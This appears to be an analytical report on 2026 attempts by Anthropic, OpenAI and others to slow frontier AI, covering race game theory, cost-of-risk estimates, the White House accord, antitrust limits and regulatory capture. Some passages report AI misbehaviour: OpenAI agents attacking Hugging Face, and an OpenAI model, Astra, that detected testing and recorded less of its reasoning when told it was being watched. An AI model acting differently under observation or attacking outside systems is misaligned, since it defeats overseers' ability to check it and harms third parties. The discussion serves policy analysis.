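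How much a wait slows Anthropic down also depends on how quickly it builds each model. If a new model takes 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%. If AI systems cut the build time to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle by almost half, and a 90-day wait makes it four times as long. Anthropic will therefore have the most reason to drop its promise once self-improvement is working well, when researchers will most need the time to check each model.

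## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier AI together

Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses slowed only the companies that chose them. In 2026, the chief executives of both companies also called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea. By early December, they had not announced any agreement to slow down together.

### Why two labs may both race

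Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down. The table shows what one of them gains, in arbitrary units. The other lab is in the same position.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 8 | 1 |
| Lab races | 10 | 4 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gains 10 instead of 8 if the rival slows down, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and gain 4 each, although they would gain 8 each if both slowed down.

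Danger that the labs share can change this. Racing while its rival slows down may be worth only 7 to a lab if it might cause a disaster that would also hurt the lab's founders. The lab then prefers to slow down if it expects its rival to, but still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. With these payoffs, a lab should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. At 70%, slowing down is worth 5.9 on average and racing is worth 6.1. Chief executives who say they would slow down if the others did may therefore be telling the truth, even while all of them race.

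Repeating the game can make a joint slowdown easier to sustain. Suppose the labs in the original game choose again every three months, and each races forever once the other has cheated. A lab that cheats gains 2 in the first quarter but loses 4 in every later one, so the slowdown can last if the labs notice cheating quickly. Recursive self-improvement could remove this protection, because a three-month lead might let one lab build AI that nobody else could catch up with, leaving its rivals no later chance to punish it.

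A law could make trust between the labs unnecessary. If it fined each lab 4 units for racing, a lone racer would be left with 6 units and two racers would each be left with nothing, so each lab would slow down whatever it expected the other to do.

### How rivalry and information affect the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) model a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

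A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 1 dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster, while a team with an e of 0 does not care who wins as long as the victory is safe.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently if s > Δ/e. The leader therefore cannot choose a level above Δ/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If the two teams are almost tied, there is hardly any safety.

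The next table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model's equations. Capability ranges from 0 to 1 except in the last row, where it ranges from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more than cutting corners.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
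| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, wider range of capability | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, while a wider range of capability makes it less likely. Armstrong and colleagues also reach a surprising conclusion, that the danger grows as teams learn more. Teams that know nothing about capabilities would often gain nothing by sacrificing safety, because the race might not be close. Teams that know it is close also know that a small cut in safety could decide it. The third row shows an exception, where teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

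The model assumes a single winner and no agreements. It also covers only information about capability, not about whether rivals are keeping their promises. Publishing test scores might make a race more dangerous, but labs could trust each other enough to slow down if inspectors could confirm that each one had done so.

### What a lower risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), estimates how much a society should pay for safety. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based largely on the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. Spread over 20 years, that $100,000 would justify spending at least 5% of output a year, or $1.5 trillion in an economy of $30 trillion.

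This simple calculation assumes the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, spending 1% of output would be justified. In Jones's fuller model, most combinations of assumptions support spending at least 1% a year, even if people care nothing about future generations. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

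The weakest part of the estimate is how much spending reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. People's choices about dangerous jobs may also be a poor guide to how much they value avoiding extinction. A company would spend much less than Jones recommends because it receives only a small part of the benefit.

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones shows why well-informed people might still disagree about slowing down. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years,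 when the total risk has reached about 4%. People accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A leader with that experience could reasonably accept more risk than someone who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper software.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

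In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed. They pointed out that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned in early September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so his protest probably cost him far more than signing a letter would have.

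On 12 September, Amodei published his essay. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He now believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

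Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to admitting the evaluators.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Musk's support is weak evidence of what he will do, because in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and incorporated xAI in the same month.

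President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the two-lab game, a promise like this helps only if it makes each lab more confident about what the other will do.

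### The November proposals

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they could better understand and monitor their models. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* points out that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

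Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

Eight days later, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could extend that wait. The law would also control the pace of development.

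UA.News reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow frontier AI. A law could limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, or it could block any model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He prefers the thresholds. They would let a company move faster by improving its safeguards, while a limit on computing power would hold back careful and careless companies alike.

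Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improve. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also said it would publish its perplexity results over time, even though rivals could learn from them. The statement did not give government a role or say what should happen to a company that passed a limit.

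In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year, but no such limit existed three and a half years later.

The table separates what three of the companies or their leaders said, what they promised and what they did.

| | Said | Promised | Did by early December |
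|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The industry should slow down, and the law should require it | To admit evaluators and try a 14-day wait | Admitted evaluators and delayed its next model by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Developers should agree on common limits | To admit evaluators and publish perplexity results | Paused training twice and shelved one model |
| Google | Hassabis supported Amodei's plan | To follow the White House accord | Released four Gemini 4 models |

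These actions have not clearly slowed the frontier. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more frontier models on 9 November. The delay to its next model may still have an effect, because the benefits of pretraining appear months later.

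### Proving that a lab has slowed down

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next pretraining run and nobody will see when it begins. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay more credible, because a false statement to investors could bring lawsuits, but rivals still cannot check the dates.

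Embedded evaluators could do so if they saw the company's plans and computer use. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, but an invited evaluator can usually see only what the company chooses to show. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Amodei says the evaluators have started work, which is still more than most companies allowed a year earlier.

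The models are also hard to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it someone was reading. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers could not say whether it was safe. A strict version of the monitoring standard that Altman and Brockman proposed in November might have stopped that release.

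Perplexity would make a poor limit on its own. Pachocki acknowledges that labs calculate it differently, so they would have to test their models on the same secret text and agree on how to count the results. Further training can also make a model better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while building much more capable agents. Altman and Brockman would use other tests as well, though companies could dispute each one.

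Labs have reason to demand proof that their competitors are holding back before they do so themselves. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Its own rules said in 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position when it dropped its promise to pause.

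### Why an agreement might be illegal

US competition law forbids rivals to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay new products could be one, even if the firms had good intentions. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

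The government has also objected when rivals held back a technology. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have a more sympathetic case, because they would be delaying a possible danger instead of a remedy. But customers could claim that the agreement kept better products off the market and sue for three times their losses.

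Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett studied a joint slowdown before the labs proposed one. Under the scheme in their paper *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would pause similar work. They would all resume only after studying the danger and putting safeguards in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a major obstacle.

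Each company can still pause on its own, and companies can lobby together for rules that bind them all. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. An agreement to share safety tests would probably be easier to defend than an agreement to postpone models. Amodei admitted in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law like the one he proposed in November would avoid this legal problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress instead of making a private agreement.

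### Google, Nvidia and the president

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases broke no known promise, because Hassabis had supported slowing the industry but had not said that Google would go first. Google may also have trained them before September. But Anthropic and OpenAI know that if they hold back their own models, customers can turn to Google.

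Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use, so it could lose sales if they trained fewer or smaller models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. The company has fought proposals to restrict or track its chips abroad. Huang argues that progress makes AI safer and that gloomy warnings discourage useful investment. He may believe this, but he has a commercial reason to say it either way. Nvidia gave up little by signing the White House accord, because internal controls and audits do not require anyone to buy fewer chips.

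Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In November, Democrats won control of Congress, which makes a safety law more likely. But Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him.

Amodei's latest plan has won few allies so far. On 1 December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics want much stricter measures, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Others disagree about who should make the rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports objections to another proposal, the Frontier AI Act, which would override some state laws for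 three years, a period a Utah legislator called "a lifetime in AI".

### Slowing down without losing to China

Amodei says US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Three 90-day waits could use up a nine-month lead if Chinese developers never waited. The loss might be smaller, because American researchers could do other work during the waits and Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models.

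He therefore wants to slow Chinese developers too, by restricting their access to chips and protecting American models from theft. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he supports three export bills, which lawmakers hope to include in a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. A large lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but the same measures make China less likely to trust those companies. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his September plan as an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance.

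In the racing model, chip restrictions could lower the danger by increasing the leader's advantage, but could also raise it by increasing enmity. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help during an emergency but does not limit what either country builds. Amodei himself calls a global agreement to pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

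### Do the leaders want rules that keep rivals out?

Many critics suspect the leading labs of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve an industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, saying it used fear to win favourable rules. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam makes a similar charge against Amodei's latest plan. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI without addressing who would control the officials with the power to shut it down.

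Rules can favour large companies. If an audit costs $100 million a year, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue spends 0.25% of that revenue on it, while a company with $200 million spends half. Safeguard requirements also favour companies that already employ hundreds of safety researchers.

In Amodei's defence, his rules target frontier companies, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller ones. He also opposes using federal law to block stricter state rules or to shield companies from negligence lawsuits. A company that only wanted an easier market would probably want both protections. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while the AI companies are arguing for regulation in front of a suspicious public.

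Some of the work happened out of view, however. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Semafor reported that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. Anthropic may have drafted that part carelessly, or it may have wanted more protection from state rules than Amodei now admits. Comparing the leaked draft with later ones would help show which.

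Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with the same trigger would slow the leaders while letting challengers catch up, the opposite of what a company trying to shut out rivals would want. A law covering every model above a fixed level of capability would also make newcomers wait, even when they were only matching what the leaders already sold.

Anthropic could also support public funding for small companies' audits, or accept stricter duties than newcomers face. If it kept supporting a bill after lawmakers added such terms, the charge of regulatory capture would become much less convincing. Working privately to remove them would be strong evidence for the charge.

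Even proof of a selfish motive would not show that the rules were bad. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the ozone treaty still worked. To judge an AI law's effect, researchers would need to check whether new companies still reached the frontier, whether prices rose and whether dangerous incidents became less common after it passed.
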